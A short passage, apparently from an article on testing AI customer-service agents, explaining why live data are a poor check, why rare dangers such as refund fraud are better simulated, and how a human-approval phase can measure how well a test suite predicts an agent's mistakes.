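However, live data rarely include a known right answer. When a customer doesn't write back, the agent may have solved the problem, or the customer may have given up. Evidence of a mistake can also arrive long after the harm is done. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues uses an agent to help doctors get approval from insurers, and learns about some mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

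Rare dangers are the strongest reason to test before release. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask the shop for a refund is a thief using someone else's account. In the two-month A/B test, each version would deal with about six thieves, too few to compare the versions, and every mistake would cost somebody money. In a test environment, the shop can simulate 200 attempted thefts in an afternoon and repeat the same ones after every change.

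Before letting the agent work unsupervised, the shop could have it recommend actions for a person to approve, an arrangement that Pan and colleagues describe. Staff would record what they would do before seeing the agent's proposal, so that it doesn't influence them. The shop could then compare the human's decision with the agent's on every real request, and find out how well its test suite predicts the agent's mistakes before any reach a customer.
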